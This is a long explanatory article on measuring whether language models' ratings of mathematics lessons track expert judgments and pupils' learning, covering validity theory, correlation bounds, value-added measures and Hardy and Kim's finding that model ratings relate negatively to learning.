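# Measuring whether language models serve the purpose of complex tasks: methods, case studies and limits

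## From a benchmark score to an effect in the world

A language model is a large pretrained system, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, that produces text in response to text. Developers and researchers compare language models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A buyer or regulator can see from a benchmark score how a model did on those items, but the buyer usually wants to know whether using the model will help, for example whether pupils will learn more or patients will recover sooner. Research on how to get from the score to that answer draws heavily on educational and psychological testing, where researchers have debated since at least the 1950s what conclusions a test score can support.

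Teaching illustrates the difficulty. If asked how a teacher should respond to a pupil who adds fractions by adding the numerators and then the denominators, a current model will probably give the textbook answer, which is to find out how the pupil is thinking before correcting the procedure. The same model may still be poor at judging how well a teacher dealt with pupils' errors from a transcript of fifteen minutes in a real classroom, full of interruptions and half-finished sentences. Even if its rating matches a trained observer's, the children in that classroom may not have learned more than the children next door.

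### Three levels and the steps between them

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), a study of models rating school mathematics lessons, describes a cascade of proxies, which are easier measurements that stand in for the one that matters. The cascade runs from the benchmark (in this study, questions about pedagogy) to the downstream task (rating a lesson) to the intended impact (what the pupils learn). The downstream task is the work people actually give a model, judged by the standards of those who do that work, and the intended impact is the result the task is meant to produce.

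Predicting performance on a downstream task from a benchmark score assumes that the test items resemble the work. That is a large assumption for lessons. Hardy and Kim point out that real classroom talk is almost absent from the internet text that developers train models on, largely because privacy law protects children, so a model rating a transcript is working far from its training data.

The step from task to impact rests on a different assumption, that experts' standards identify whatever produces the result. Observers score a lesson against a rubric based on a theory of good teaching that may be incomplete. Checking this assumption is slow because the learning shows up months later. The learning also has many causes besides the teacher, and it concerns a whole class over a school year, while the rating covers a few minutes of one lesson. Hardy and Kim expect the same problem in clinical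 decision support, where outcomes may arrive weeks or months after the advice, and in content moderation, where much of the harm goes unobserved.

In practice, people often jump straight from the first level to the last. According to *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, benchmarks once served mainly to compare methods, and a training technique that did better on a standard set of images tended to do better elsewhere too. Now people use benchmarks to rank the models themselves and treat the scores as a proxy for usefulness, often without enough evidence that the proxy holds. Benchmarks also have a role in law. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the brief, notes that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act names them among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers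 of models in the high-risk class have considerably more obligations.

### Reliability and validity

Two ideas from testing help show where such a jump goes wrong. One is reliability, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it with other raters, items or occasions. *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (Guarino and Stacy, 2012) defines reliability for classroom observation as the fraction of variation in scores that comes from true differences in teaching quality.

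The report they were reviewing shows how low that fraction can be. In the Measures of Effective Teaching Project, a large US study, trained raters scored videotaped lessons with five observation instruments. On one of these, CLASS, lasting differences between teachers accounted for 31% of the variation in scores. Differences between one teacher's lessons accounted for 27%, the general leniency or harshness of raters for 8%, and a remainder, including disagreement over particular lessons, for 34%. A score from one rater watching one lesson therefore has a reliability of 0.31. Averaging scores from four lessons, each with a different rater, cuts the last three parts to a quarter of their size and raises reliability to about 31/(31 + 69/4), or 0.64. The project reports 0.63.

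Across all five instruments, the reliability of scores from a single lesson ranged from 0.14 to 0.37. Guarino and Stacy calculate that, at 0.37, a teacher whose quality is one standard deviation above average has a 22% chance of scoring below average. The chance is still about 8% at 0.67, the highest reliability with four lessons.

A reliable measurement can still measure the wrong thing. The Measures of Effective Teaching Project warns that if agreement between raters becomes the goal, designers will drift towards questions that need no judgment, such as whether the teacher wrote the lesson's objective on the board or wore a tie. Likewise, a language model with its sampling randomness turned off will return nearly the same rating for the same transcript every time, but this is no evidence that the rating is good.

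Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. It is therefore a property of the claim rather than the test, and a single test can support one claim and not another. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They give the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The score is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which may well be true but needs other support.

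Testing specialists distinguish kinds of validity by what could make an inference from a score wrong. Construct validity concerns whether a score measures the abstract quality it is named after, and only that quality. An arithmetic test made up of long word problems, for example, partly measures reading. One check is whether a score agrees more with measures of the same quality than with measures of related ones. In the Measures of Effective Teaching Project, two instruments written specifically for mathematics lessons correlated at 0.85 after correction for noise, while their correlations with two general-purpose instruments ranged from 0.67 to 0.74. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the mathematics instruments measure something that the general-purpose ones do not.

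Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard that people already trust, measured either at the same time (concurrent validity) or later (predictive validity). A university entrance exam has predictive validity if high scorers later get better degrees. External validity is whether a result holds in a different setting. A model that picks the right answer from four options may do worse when a user asks the same question without giving options. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score. If a school pays bonuses for writing the objective on the board, teachers will write it there, and the score will rise whether or not the teaching improves. Salaudeen and colleagues add content validity, which is whether the test items cover all the relevant cases.

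Linking task performance to impact is mostly a question of predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts the real outcome. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that if a score reliably predicts the outcome of interest, it is valid for that use, even if nobody can say what quality it measures. This seems right, but a correlation nobody can explain may fail in a new school district or with a new model, and evaluators will have no theory to help them predict the failure.

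### What "alignment" means here

Hardy and Kim use the word "alignment" to mean agreement in ranking. They ask whether the model puts any two lessons in the same order as the experts do, and in the same order as ranking them by the pupils' learning would. Alignment in this sense doesn't depend on whether the model generally gives higher or lower marks than a human observer.

Most writing on AI safety uses "alignment" more broadly, to mean that a system does what people intend. Someone who asks a model to apply a rubric to a lesson ultimately wants better teaching, so a model can follow the instruction to the letter and still fail that person. Impact alignment, the degree to which a model's judgments or outputs agree with, or bring about, the intended impact, is a measurable part of this broader notion. A poor result may occur because the model applies a mistaken standard, the transcript omits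 important evidence, or the measure of learning is mostly noise. The ranking figure alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and a poor result does not show that the model has aims of its own.

A model's ratings can also agree with an outcome without causing it. Even ratings that tracked learning perfectly would not raise any child's attainment until somebody did something useful with them.

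### Why two good links do not make a good chain

A language model's ratings may not agree with pupils' learning even if they agree well with experts' ratings, and experts' ratings agree with learning. A developer who shows the first link and cites older research for the second may therefore not have shown that the model's ratings agree with learning. In *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, Safer and Watson (2008) derive how strong two positive correlations, between X and Y and between Y and Z, must be to guarantee a given correlation between X and Z. They address the case where the two correlations come from different studies.

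Good Morning America retells a baseball example from a 2001 article by Langford, Schwertman and Owens in the *American Statistician*. Among New York Yankees with more than 300 at-bats, players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs. But players who hit more triples did not tend to hit more home runs. Both count as base hits, so each adds to the total, but the fast runners who hit triples are not necessarily the strong hitters who hit home runs.

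*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a short proof for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Let X be the model's ratings, Y the experts' ratings and Z the outcome, each rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. Let a be the correlation of X with Y, and b that of Y with Z. Now split X into a part that follows the experts and a remainder, and do the same with Z:

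X = aY + √(1 − a²) · U

Z = bY + √(1 − b²) · V

U stands for everything in the model's ratings that the experts' ratings do not account for, and V for everything in the outcome that they do not account for. Both have variance one and no correlation with Y. Multiply the two lines together, take the average, and the cross terms vanish:

corr(X, Z) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · corr(U, V)

The values of a and b don't restrict corr(U, V), which can be anything from −1 to 1. The correlation between model and outcome can therefore be anything from ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). If a and b are both positive, the lower end is above zero only if a²b² > (1 − a²)(1 − b²), which simplifies to a² + b² > 1. If a and b are equal, each must exceed about 0.71.

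Real figures for teaching are nowhere near that. The Measures of Effective Teaching Project found a correlation of 0.18 between teachers' CLASS ratings and the mathematics gains of the pupils they had taught the year before, and Hardy and Kim compare their own results with this figure. If b = 0.18 and a model agrees with the experts at a = 0.6, which would be respectable, then ab is about 0.11, the square root is about 0.79, and the model's correlation with learning may lie anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.90. That correlation is guaranteed to be positive only if the model agrees with the experts at more than about 0.98. Choosing another instrument would not help much, since the project's four mathematics figures range from 0.09 to 0.27.

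Most of that range is unlikely. To reach −0.68, everything in the model's ratings that departs from the experts' would have to be perfectly negatively correlated with everything else that affects learning. But with these numbers, corr(U, V) only has to fall below about −0.14 for the sign to turn negative. This could happen if the model gives slightly higher ratings to fluent, uninterrupted explanation, and lessons of that sort leave pupils less time to work things out for themselves.

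*When is correlation transitive* also proves that if three quantities are drawn at random, in a precise geometric sense, and two of their correlations are known to be a and b, the expected third correlation is ab. The two links are therefore some evidence of the third, and 0.11 is a fair first guess. Commenters on the post add that knowing what drives the correlations allows a better guess. Correlation often passes along a chain of causes, or between two effects of one cause, but it need not pass through a common effect, as with the base hits. Expert ratings could easily be a common effect. If observers reward both polished delivery and the practices that help pupils learn, their ratings will correlate with each, and a model that detects only polish will agree with the experts without measuring learning.

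The same problem affects Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered oppositely. *Compatibility and attainability of matrices of correlation-based measures of concordance* (2018) proves that any table of taus that can occur is also a possible table of ordinary correlations, so the limits above hold for tau too. If there are no ties, counting pairs gives tighter limits. Whenever the model and the outcome order two lessons differently, the experts must disagree with exactly one of them. The number of disagreements between model and outcome therefore cannot exceed the experts' disagreements with the model plus their disagreements with the outcome. So if the experts' tau is a with the model and b with the outcome, the third tau is at least a + b − 1. Taus of 0.6 and 0.18 would leave the third between −0.22 and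 0.58, a much narrower range than before, but one that still includes both negative and positive values.

The correlation of 0.18 probably understates the real link, because noise in either measurement lowers an observed correlation. The Measures of Effective Teaching Project corrects for noise in the pupil gains by using the correlation between a teacher's gains in one year and the next, which was 0.48 for mathematics. If two equally noisy measurements of the same thing correlate at 0.48, each correlates with the thing itself at the square root of that, about 0.69. Dividing 0.18 by 0.69 gives roughly 0.26 as the correlation between the ratings and a teacher's lasting contribution to test results (the project, working from unrounded figures, reports 0.25). Correcting for noise in the ratings as well, using their reliability of 0.63 for four lessons, would raise the correlation to a little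 over 0.3.

Guarino and Stacy have doubts about the correction, which assumes that the measure of pupil gains is unbiased and that its errors are independent of the true value. They see reasons to question both assumptions, because pupils were not assigned to these teachers at random and the districts used different state tests. They also doubt that test gains capture everything useful that children learn in school, in which case the outcome at the end of the chain is itself a proxy. Even if the correction is sound, with b at 0.3 a model would have to agree with the experts at about 0.95 before a positive link to learning was certain. The only way to find out the sign of that link is to compare the model's ratings with learning directly, in the same classrooms.

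## How the classroom study measures agreement with experts and with learning

Comparing model ratings directly with learning requires lesson records, expert ratings of those lessons and pupils' test results, all from the same classrooms. Hardy and Kim, who presented their study at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, know of only two datasets with all three. One belongs to the Measures of Effective Teaching Project and is not public. They used the other, which comes from the Main Study of the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE). That study followed about 350 teachers of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics in four US school districts over three years.

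### Lessons and raters

*The NCTE Transcripts* (Demszky and Hill, 2022) contains transcripts of 1,660 of the project's lessons, which 317 teachers taught between 2010 and 2013. An average lesson runs to about 5,700 words, and the teacher speaks 88% of them. The teacher wore one microphone and a second recorded the class, so the record of pupils' speech is less complete. Transcribers marked something as inaudible in 21% of pupils' utterances, compared with 4% of teachers'. About two-thirds of the pupils received free or reduced-price school lunches, the usual US indicator of low family income.

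The project's own raters had scored the lessons from video with two instruments. The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) covers teaching in general, including how warm and orderly the classroom is. Raters score its 12 items from 1 to 7 for every 15 minutes of the lesson. Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) covers the mathematics itself, with 13 items scored from 1 to 3 for every seven and a half minutes. The project employed 19 raters for CLASS and 63 for MQI, and checked their scoring against common standards throughout. It recruited the MQI raters for their knowledge of mathematics teaching. At least two people rated each lesson on MQI, but only one on CLASS.

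Hardy and Kim concentrate on four of these 25 items. Two come from CLASS. Behaviour management measures how well the teacher encourages good conduct and prevents misconduct, and instructional dialogue measures whether questions and discussion build on one another towards understanding. The other two come from MQI. Remediation of errors gets a high score only if the teacher addresses the misunderstanding behind a pupil's mistake. Hardy and Kim reverse the scores for imprecision in mathematical language so that a higher score is better.

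An earlier statistical analysis had sorted the items into four groups, and scores on items within a group tend to rise and fall together. The study takes one item from each group. Where Hardy and Kim had figures on rater agreement, they chose the item on which human raters agreed most. This gives the models a target that is fairly stable by the standards of classroom observation.

### What the models read

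The test lessons and prompts come from *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?* (Wang and Demszky, 2023), an early test of whether a model could score lessons and advise teachers. Wang and Demszky used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and found that its scores correlated only weakly with the human raters' scores on every item. Hardy and Kim used the same lessons and prompts to test many more models.

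Each prompt contains part of a transcript and asks for a rating on one item. The basic version describes the item in a sentence or two. Another version adds a short explanation of what low, middle and high scores mean, and a third asks the model to reason step by step before answering. None includes examples of rated lessons. The researchers set the models' sampling randomness to zero.

Two of Wang and Demszky's choices affect how closely the models' task matches the raters'. They divided each transcript into segments with equal numbers of utterances, apparently because the transcripts had no usable time markings; they describe none. The human raters scored fifteen-minute segments. If a class worked silently for ten of those minutes, the model's segment would extend into a part of the lesson that the rater scored separately. Wang and Demszky also excluded transcripts in which a tenth or more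 of the pupils' contributions had an inaudible passage, because ChatGPT over-interpreted the gaps. For example, it treated one inaudible reply as a sign that the pupil might feel ignored. The exclusion is sensible, but it probably biases the sample towards quieter classrooms.

The larger difference is that the raters watched a video while the models read transcripts. This may matter little for imprecise mathematical language, since most of the evidence is in the words. But a teacher who manages behaviour well often does so by walking over to a desk or waiting for silence, and neither appears in a transcript.

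The study used sixteen models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Google's LearnLM. Hardy and Kim chose four for their high scores on general and pedagogical benchmarks at the time, and partly for variety, and added LearnLM because it is designed for education. Newer models have since superseded all of these, so the study's figures may not hold for current ones. The study has 103,148 observations, each a rating by one model, with one prompt, of one item in one segment.

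### Kendall's tau

To calculate Kendall's tau, take every possible pair of lessons and ask whether two sources put the pair in the same order. Suppose experts rank four lessons A, B, C, D from best to worst. A model ranks them A, C, D, B, and the pupils' gains rank them B, A, D, C. Four lessons make six pairs:

| Pair | Experts prefer | Model prefers | Gains favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | B |
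| A and C | A | A | A |
| A and D | A | A | A |
| B and C | B | C | B |
| B and D | B | D | B |
| C and D | C | C | D |

The model agrees with the experts on four pairs and disagrees on two, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The experts also agree with the gains on four of the six pairs, so that tau is also 0.33. But the model agrees with the gains on only two pairs, A and C and A and D, so their tau is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. This is the lowest value possible given the other two, since 0.33 + 0.33 − 1 = −0.33. In this example, reversing the model's ranking would make it a better guide to learning, but a school that saw only the first two figures might reasonably conclude that the original ranking was a passable one.

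Real ratings contain many ties, especially on MQI, where most segments get a 1 because the practice in question simply doesn't occur. Hardy and Kim's version of tau counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement and adjusts the denominator:

tau = (agreements − disagreements) / √(P × Q)

Here P is the number of pairs that one source separates, and Q is the number that the other separates. If the model gave lesson A a 3 and the other three lessons a 2, it would separate only three pairs. It would agree with the experts on all three, so tau would be 3/√(3 × 6), or 0.71. The ties among B, C and D lower tau, but by less than putting them in the wrong order would.

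Hardy and Kim prefer rankings to raw scores because people and models use rating scales differently. Suppose a model gives nearly every lesson a 4 or a 5 out of 7, while the experts range from 2 to 6. Subtracting one set of scores from the other would make the model look badly wrong even if it ordered the lessons well. Rankings also allow comparisons between sources with different units, which the study uses to set up simple baselines, such as always ranking the more experienced teacher higher, or the teacher whose pupils gained more the year before. Without these baselines, it would be hard to say whether a tau of 0.05 is disappointing or about as good as anyone can do.

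Tau does not account for how far apart two lessons are, so putting two nearly equal lessons in the wrong order counts as much as putting the worst lesson above the best. It also would not show that a model scored every lesson too high by the same amount, which would matter to a school that sends every teacher below a 3 for extra training.

### Value-added measures

For pupils' learning, the study uses value-added measures, which estimate how much a teacher's pupils gained beyond what their earlier results and circumstances predict. Average test scores would not do, because they depend heavily on what pupils knew when they arrived. A typical value-added model is a regression:

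A = βX + γC + μ + ε

A is a pupil's score at the end of the year. X stands for the pupil's earlier scores and background, and C for the make-up of the class, such as the average earlier score of the pupil's classmates. The regression estimates the weights β and γ from all the pupils together. The rest of the score is split into μ, the part common to one teacher's pupils, and ε, the part particular to each pupil. Suppose the regression predicts that a pupil will score 0.20 standard deviations above average, and the pupil scores 0.35 above. The difference is +0.15, and the teacher's value-added is roughly the average of these differences over the class.

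The average for one class is noisy. If the differences between pupils' actual and predicted scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 20 pupils has a standard error of 0.5/√20, or about 0.11. Most published estimates of the real spread between teachers in mathematics are between 0.1 and 0.2, so the noise in one year's average can be nearly as large as the real differences between teachers.

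The NCTE data help here because the pupils took two tests. One was their state's official test, and the other was a test with no official consequences that the project gave for its own research. Each teacher therefore has two value-added scores for each year. Hardy and Kim "stack" them, which means that they enter both scores for the same teacher and year and compare each rating with both. They then divide the resulting tau by the square root of the tau between the two value-added scores:

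corrected tau = observed tau / √(tau between the two tests' value-added scores)

The Measures of Effective Teaching Project corrected for noise in the same way. For example, if the two value-added scores had a tau of 0.3 (an invented figure), an observed tau of −0.10 between a model and learning would become −0.10/√0.3, or about −0.18.

This rule is exact for ordinary correlations if the two measurements are equally noisy and their errors are independent, but only approximate for tau. Hardy and Kim say their findings also hold if they convert tau to an ordinary correlation with Greiner's formula, r = sin(π × tau/2), which applies to normally distributed quantities. In the invented example, converting both figures, correcting, and converting back gives a tau of about −0.15, so applying the rule directly to tau overcorrects a little. Neither method can make a negative tau positive or change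 the order of the models, because each model's figure on an item is divided by the same number.

The corrections in the two studies also remove different errors. The Measures of Effective Teaching Project compared a teacher's gains in two different years, with different pupils, so the effect of having an easy class counted as noise. Hardy and Kim's two tests come from the same pupils in the same year. An unusually cooperative class, or a long absence by the teacher, would affect both scores in the same way, and the correction would count that effect as part of the teacher's real contribution.

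As a further check, Hardy and Kim use another regression to remove from value-added any differences associated with district, grade, class size, pupils' backgrounds, the time of year and how typical the segment was of that teacher. They report that their conclusions still hold with this adjusted outcome. But the regression also removes differences associated with the teacher's knowledge of mathematics, which is harder to justify. If knowledgeable teachers teach better lessons, a model that rates those lessons higher gets no credit for it under the adjusted outcome.

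### The faint signal in expert ratings

Hardy and Kim first checked whether the experts' ratings were related to value-added, because if they weren't, it would be unreasonable to expect a model's ratings to be. They found a very weak positive relation on all four items. The third column of this table converts each tau into the share of pairs that would be in the same order by expert rating and by gains if there were no ties; chance would give 50%.

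| Item | Experts' tau with learning | Pairs in the same order | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | 0.07 | 53.5% | 7 of 7 |
| Instructional dialogue | 0.02 | 51% | 7 of 7 |
| Precision of language | 0.12 | 56% | 7 of 7 |
| Remediation of errors | 0.02 | 51% | 5 of 7 |

The seven checks test whether this signal appears under different methods of analysis. Tau and the lower end of its 90% confidence interval must both be positive. Two outlier-resistant methods of fitting a line must both give an upward slope. The experts must do better than random ratings, and at least as well as ranking teachers by experience. The difference between the top quarter and the bottom quarter must be in the right direction.

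Remediation clearly fails the last of these. The paper's table gives it a total of five out of seven but marks no other failure. The figures suggest where the second failure lies. Ranking teachers by years of experience gives a tau of 0.04 for this item, and the experts reach only 0.02. This is awkward because getting to the root of a pupil's mistake is close to what most people mean by good mathematics teaching.

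The checks may also be easier to pass than they look. For remediation, the lower end of the confidence interval is only 0.001. Hardy and Kim cite a formula by Fieller and colleagues for their intervals, in which the width depends on the number of independent observations. An interval this narrow requires well over a thousand, but the project had only about 350 teachers, and every segment a teacher taught in a given year shares the same value-added scores. If the calculation treats segments as independent, the true interval is wider and probably includes zero. With one observation for each of the 317 teachers in the transcripts, chance alone would give a tau between about −0.07 and 0.07 in 95% of samples. Only the figure for language is clearly outside that range, although averaging each teacher's ratings first would make them more reliable and might raise the other figures.

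These results are not unique to NCTE. The highest of the four taus, 0.12, converts to a Pearson correlation of about 0.19 under Greiner's formula, close to the 0.18 from the Measures of Effective Teaching Project. The project's figure came from averages over several lessons, while the taus come from short segments.

### Is value-added a gold standard?

Hardy and Kim say value-added is widely considered the "gold standard" for estimating a teacher's effect on learning. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers estimate teachers' value-added from past years, assign classes to teachers at random, and check whether pupils' scores then differ by as much as the estimates predict. In *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement* (2008), Kane and Staiger did this with 78 pairs of classrooms in Los Angeles. They found that estimates adjusted for pupils' earlier scores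 predicted the differences with no detectable bias. The Measures of Effective Teaching Project later reached a similar conclusion with a larger sample.

NCTE also ran such an experiment in its third year, randomly assigning teachers to class lists that the schools had drawn up, as Demszky and Hill explain. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Three Teacher Quality Measures* (2019), which Hardy and Kim cite, Bacher-Hicks, Chin, Kane and Staiger combined the results with those of the two earlier experiments and found that value-added was an unbiased predictor of how much a teacher's new pupils would learn.

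In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (2014), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff instead used a natural experiment. They examined school and tax records for more than a million children to see what happened when teachers moved between schools or grades. When a teacher with high value-added arrived, the grade's average score rose by about as much as the estimates predicted. It should have barely changed if value-added were mostly a matter of which pupils a teacher gets. A companion paper found that pupils of teachers with high value-added were later more likely to go to college and earned more.

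This is strong evidence that value-added is right on average, but weaker evidence for the comparisons in Hardy and Kim's study. The experiments shuffled classes among teachers in the same school, so they mostly show that value-added works for comparing teachers within a school. But tau compares every lesson with every other, and most pairs come from different schools, many from different districts.

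The American Statistical Association was more cautious in its 2014 statement on value-added models. It said these models typically measure correlation rather than causation, so an apparent teacher effect may come from something the model leaves out. It also said most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in pupils' scores to teachers. The association was mainly worried about schools using the estimates to reward or dismiss individual teachers, which requires more precision than a research study does, but its point about causation applies to research too.

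Jesse Rothstein, an economist, devised a test for that problem in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010). A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what pupils learned in fourth grade, so a sound model should find no such effect. Rothstein applied common value-added models to data from North Carolina and found large effects. The most likely explanation is that pupils' assignment to teachers is related to how much they gained the year before. A child who scored badly by chance in fourth grade will tend to score better in fifth, whoever the teacher is, so a teacher who receives many such children will look better than they are.

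Defenders of value-added replied that sound estimates can fail the test. Goldhaber and Chaplin showed in 2015 that if schools assign pupils by earlier scores, and the value-added model includes those scores, the estimates for fifth grade may be unbiased even though the impossible effects on fourth grade appear. Rothstein then examined the natural experiment in a 2017 comment. He reproduced Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff's main results with the North Carolina data, but found that when teachers moved, the preparation of the pupils changed too. After adjusting for this, he estimated a moderate bias, with a variance perhaps 10% to 35% as large as the variance of the real differences between teachers. Chetty and colleagues dispute the adjustment, and the question remains unsettled.

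In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (2019), Bitler, Corcoran, Domina and Penner fitted ordinary value-added models to the heights of pupils in New York City. The models produced "teacher effects" on height that varied nearly as much as the effects on mathematics and reading, even though teachers do not make children taller. Further analysis showed that the height effects were mostly noise, because with a few dozen pupils per teacher, some classes will grow more than expected by chance.

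The height result and Rothstein's affect a study of models differently. Noise of the kind Bitler and colleagues found pulls tau towards zero, which the correction described above is meant to undo. Bias from how pupils are assigned to teachers can push tau in either direction, and no correction for noise will remove it. Suppose some teachers often receive pupils who had a bad previous year. Their lessons may contain more hesitation and confusion, which lowers the model's scores, while the pupils' natural recovery raises the teachers' value-added. The model would then appear to give higher scores to classrooms where children learn less, even if it had rated the teaching accurately. The third-year lessons offer some protection because classes were randomly assigned to teachers, but they make up only 347 of the 1,660 transcripts.

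The tests also leave out some effects of teaching. Blazar and Pollard, in *Challenges and Tradeoffs of "Good" Teaching* (2022), report that teachers who are good at raising mathematics scores sometimes do so in ways that leave pupils less happy or engaged. A model that rewarded warmth and participation might therefore disagree with value-added scores and still be measuring something that parents and schools want. I think "gold standard" is too strong a term for value-added scores, though it is hard to name a better measure of learning that exists for several hundred classrooms.

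### Using a weak signal in aggregate

Hardy and Kim accept much of this criticism. They call value-added scores "imperfect, high-variance estimates of causal impact" and suggest calling labels of this quality a "pewter standard". They argue that the study needs only the assumption that better teaching goes with larger gains on average, not an accurate score for any particular teacher. Over many pairs of lessons, a model that recognised better teaching should then score somewhat above zero, even if the gains put a large share of individual pairs in the wrong order.

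This is a good answer to the objection about noise. Experts, experienced teachers and models are also all compared with the same noisy outcome, so the noise does not by itself favour any of them. But more ratings help only up to a point, because using sixteen models and three prompts adds observations without adding teachers. If a mediocre teacher had a lucky year, every model is compared with the same misleading score. The 103,148 observations describe the models' behaviour in detail, but the evidence on how that behaviour relates to learning still comes from a few hundred classrooms.

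Other work suggests that classroom transcripts contain some evidence of how much a class will learn, despite the inaudible pupils and the missing video. Demszky and Hill trained a small language model to spot moves in classroom talk such as a teacher taking up a pupil's idea, a question that probes a pupil's thinking, or a pupil explaining their reasoning. They averaged the results over each teacher's lessons in a year and compared them with value-added, controlling for the characteristics of teachers and classes. All three moves were significantly and positively related to value-added. Hardy (2025), in *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, likewise reports that combined scores from custom models align with pupils' learning. Both systems were built for classroom talk, whereas the models in Hardy and Kim's study had only a short description of what to look for.

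## What the classroom study found, and why combining models made it worse

Hardy and Kim found that the sixteen models in the classroom study rated lessons much more like one another than like the experts. On average, a model's ratings of one aspect of a lesson had more in common with another model's ratings of a different aspect than with an expert's ratings of the same aspect.

### How alike the models are

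The study measures this resemblance with distance correlation, which can detect relations between two sets of ratings that tau would miss. Suppose one rater gives three lessons scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 1 and 3. Tau and the ordinary correlation are both zero, although the first rater's scores are enough to predict the second's.

Distance correlation starts with a table for each rater of the gaps between the scores for every pair of lessons. In the example, these gaps are 1, 1 and 2 for one rater and 2, 2 and 0 for the other. The calculation subtracts the row and column averages from each entry, then adds back the average of the whole table. Averaging the products of matching entries in the two tables gives a measure of dependence, which a final division puts on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the squared distance correlation is 0.32. In large samples, it is zero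 only if the two sets of ratings are independent. In small samples, the simple formula gives a value above zero even for unrelated ratings, so Hardy and Kim use a corrected version.

Distance correlation does not measure the direction of a relationship. Two raters who ranked the lessons in exactly opposite order, with the same spacing, would get a value of 1. A high value therefore shows that the models' ratings are related, but we need other evidence to say that they agree. Hardy and Kim provide some in a separate analysis, in which the models often erred in the same direction on the same item and lesson.

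Noise in the human ratings would by itself produce part of the gap between models and experts. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) reports that two human raters' scores for remediation of errors correlate at only 0.32, so a model that measured remediation perfectly would correlate with a single rater at about √0.32, or 0.57. This limit doesn't apply to the correlation between two models with their randomness turned off.

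The experts' ratings of the four items are fairly distinct, but the models' ratings of all four tend to rise and fall together, which noise doesn't explain. Psychologists call this a halo effect when human raters do it, because a general impression of the lesson affects every score. Hardy and Kim think the models share a rough idea of what good teaching sounds like and apply it whichever item they are rating.

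### Closer to the experts, but no closer to learning

Models with a higher tau with the experts did not have a higher tau with the pupils' gains, though they should have if expert ratings were a good proxy for learning. In many cases, a model that agreed more with the experts had a more negative relation with learning, meaning that it tended to give higher ratings to teachers whose pupils gained less. The experts' own taus with learning in this comparison were small but positive, between 0.03 and 0.14.

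Some smaller or older models did slightly better on learning while agreeing less with the experts. After looking at the failures, Hardy and Kim suspect that these models were not really applying the rubric, but responding to superficial features of the transcripts that happened to go with higher gains in this sample. That may be right, but it is convenient, and a sceptic could offer the same explanation for any favourable result.

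Extra reasoning made no measurable difference to either kind of agreement. The study compared models from the same family with and without training for long reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. It also compared the prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning with the ones that don't. The result makes it less likely that the models used too little reasoning.

The results look worse when value-added is adjusted for factors such as district, class size and pupils' backgrounds. This analysis also includes three items from Wang and Demszky's original set that Hardy and Kim left out of the main study. The table gives the mean association between the models' ratings and the adjusted value-added.

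| Item | Mean association with learning | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | −0.356 | −0.426 to −0.287 |
| Remediation of errors | −0.233 | −0.282 to −0.183 |
| Teacher's explanations | −0.212 | −0.261 to −0.162 |
| Precision of language | −0.181 | −0.230 to −0.131 |
| Positive classroom climate | −0.141 | −0.212 to −0.071 |
| Instructional dialogue | −0.139 | −0.210 to −0.069 |
| Pupils' questions and reasoning | −0.124 | −0.174 to −0.074 |
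| All items | −0.156 | −0.205 to −0.107 |

If these figures are ordinary taus without ties, the models put about 42% of pairs of lessons in the same order as the gains did, and about 32% for behaviour management. Guessing would give 50%. The overall tau is closer to zero than the plain average of the seven items, −0.198, so it must come from a different way of pooling the results.

The intervals are probably too narrow, for the same reason the experts' were. Hardy counts 223 teachers in Wang and Demszky's set of ratings. With one observation per teacher, chance alone would give a tau between about −0.09 and 0.09 in 95% of samples, and correcting for noise in value-added would widen that range. Averaging over the sixteen models hardly narrows it because they are so similar. The overall −0.156 is therefore less certain than it looks, though −0.356 for behaviour management is hard to attribute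 to chance. The "noise control" adjustment also leaves most of the noise in, because the regression accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in value-added.

### Two ways of combining the models

Averaging several observers is the standard remedy for unreliable ratings, and it worked well for the human raters in the Measures of Effective Teaching Project. Hardy and Kim tried two versions with models. One is a weighted average, in which a model counts for more if it scores higher on a benchmark of knowledge about teaching:

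combined rating = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w_K S_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

S is each model's rating of the lesson, and w is that model's benchmark score. The other version takes three models at a time and keeps only the lessons that all three rated identically. The researchers ran both versions for every combination of models and prompts.

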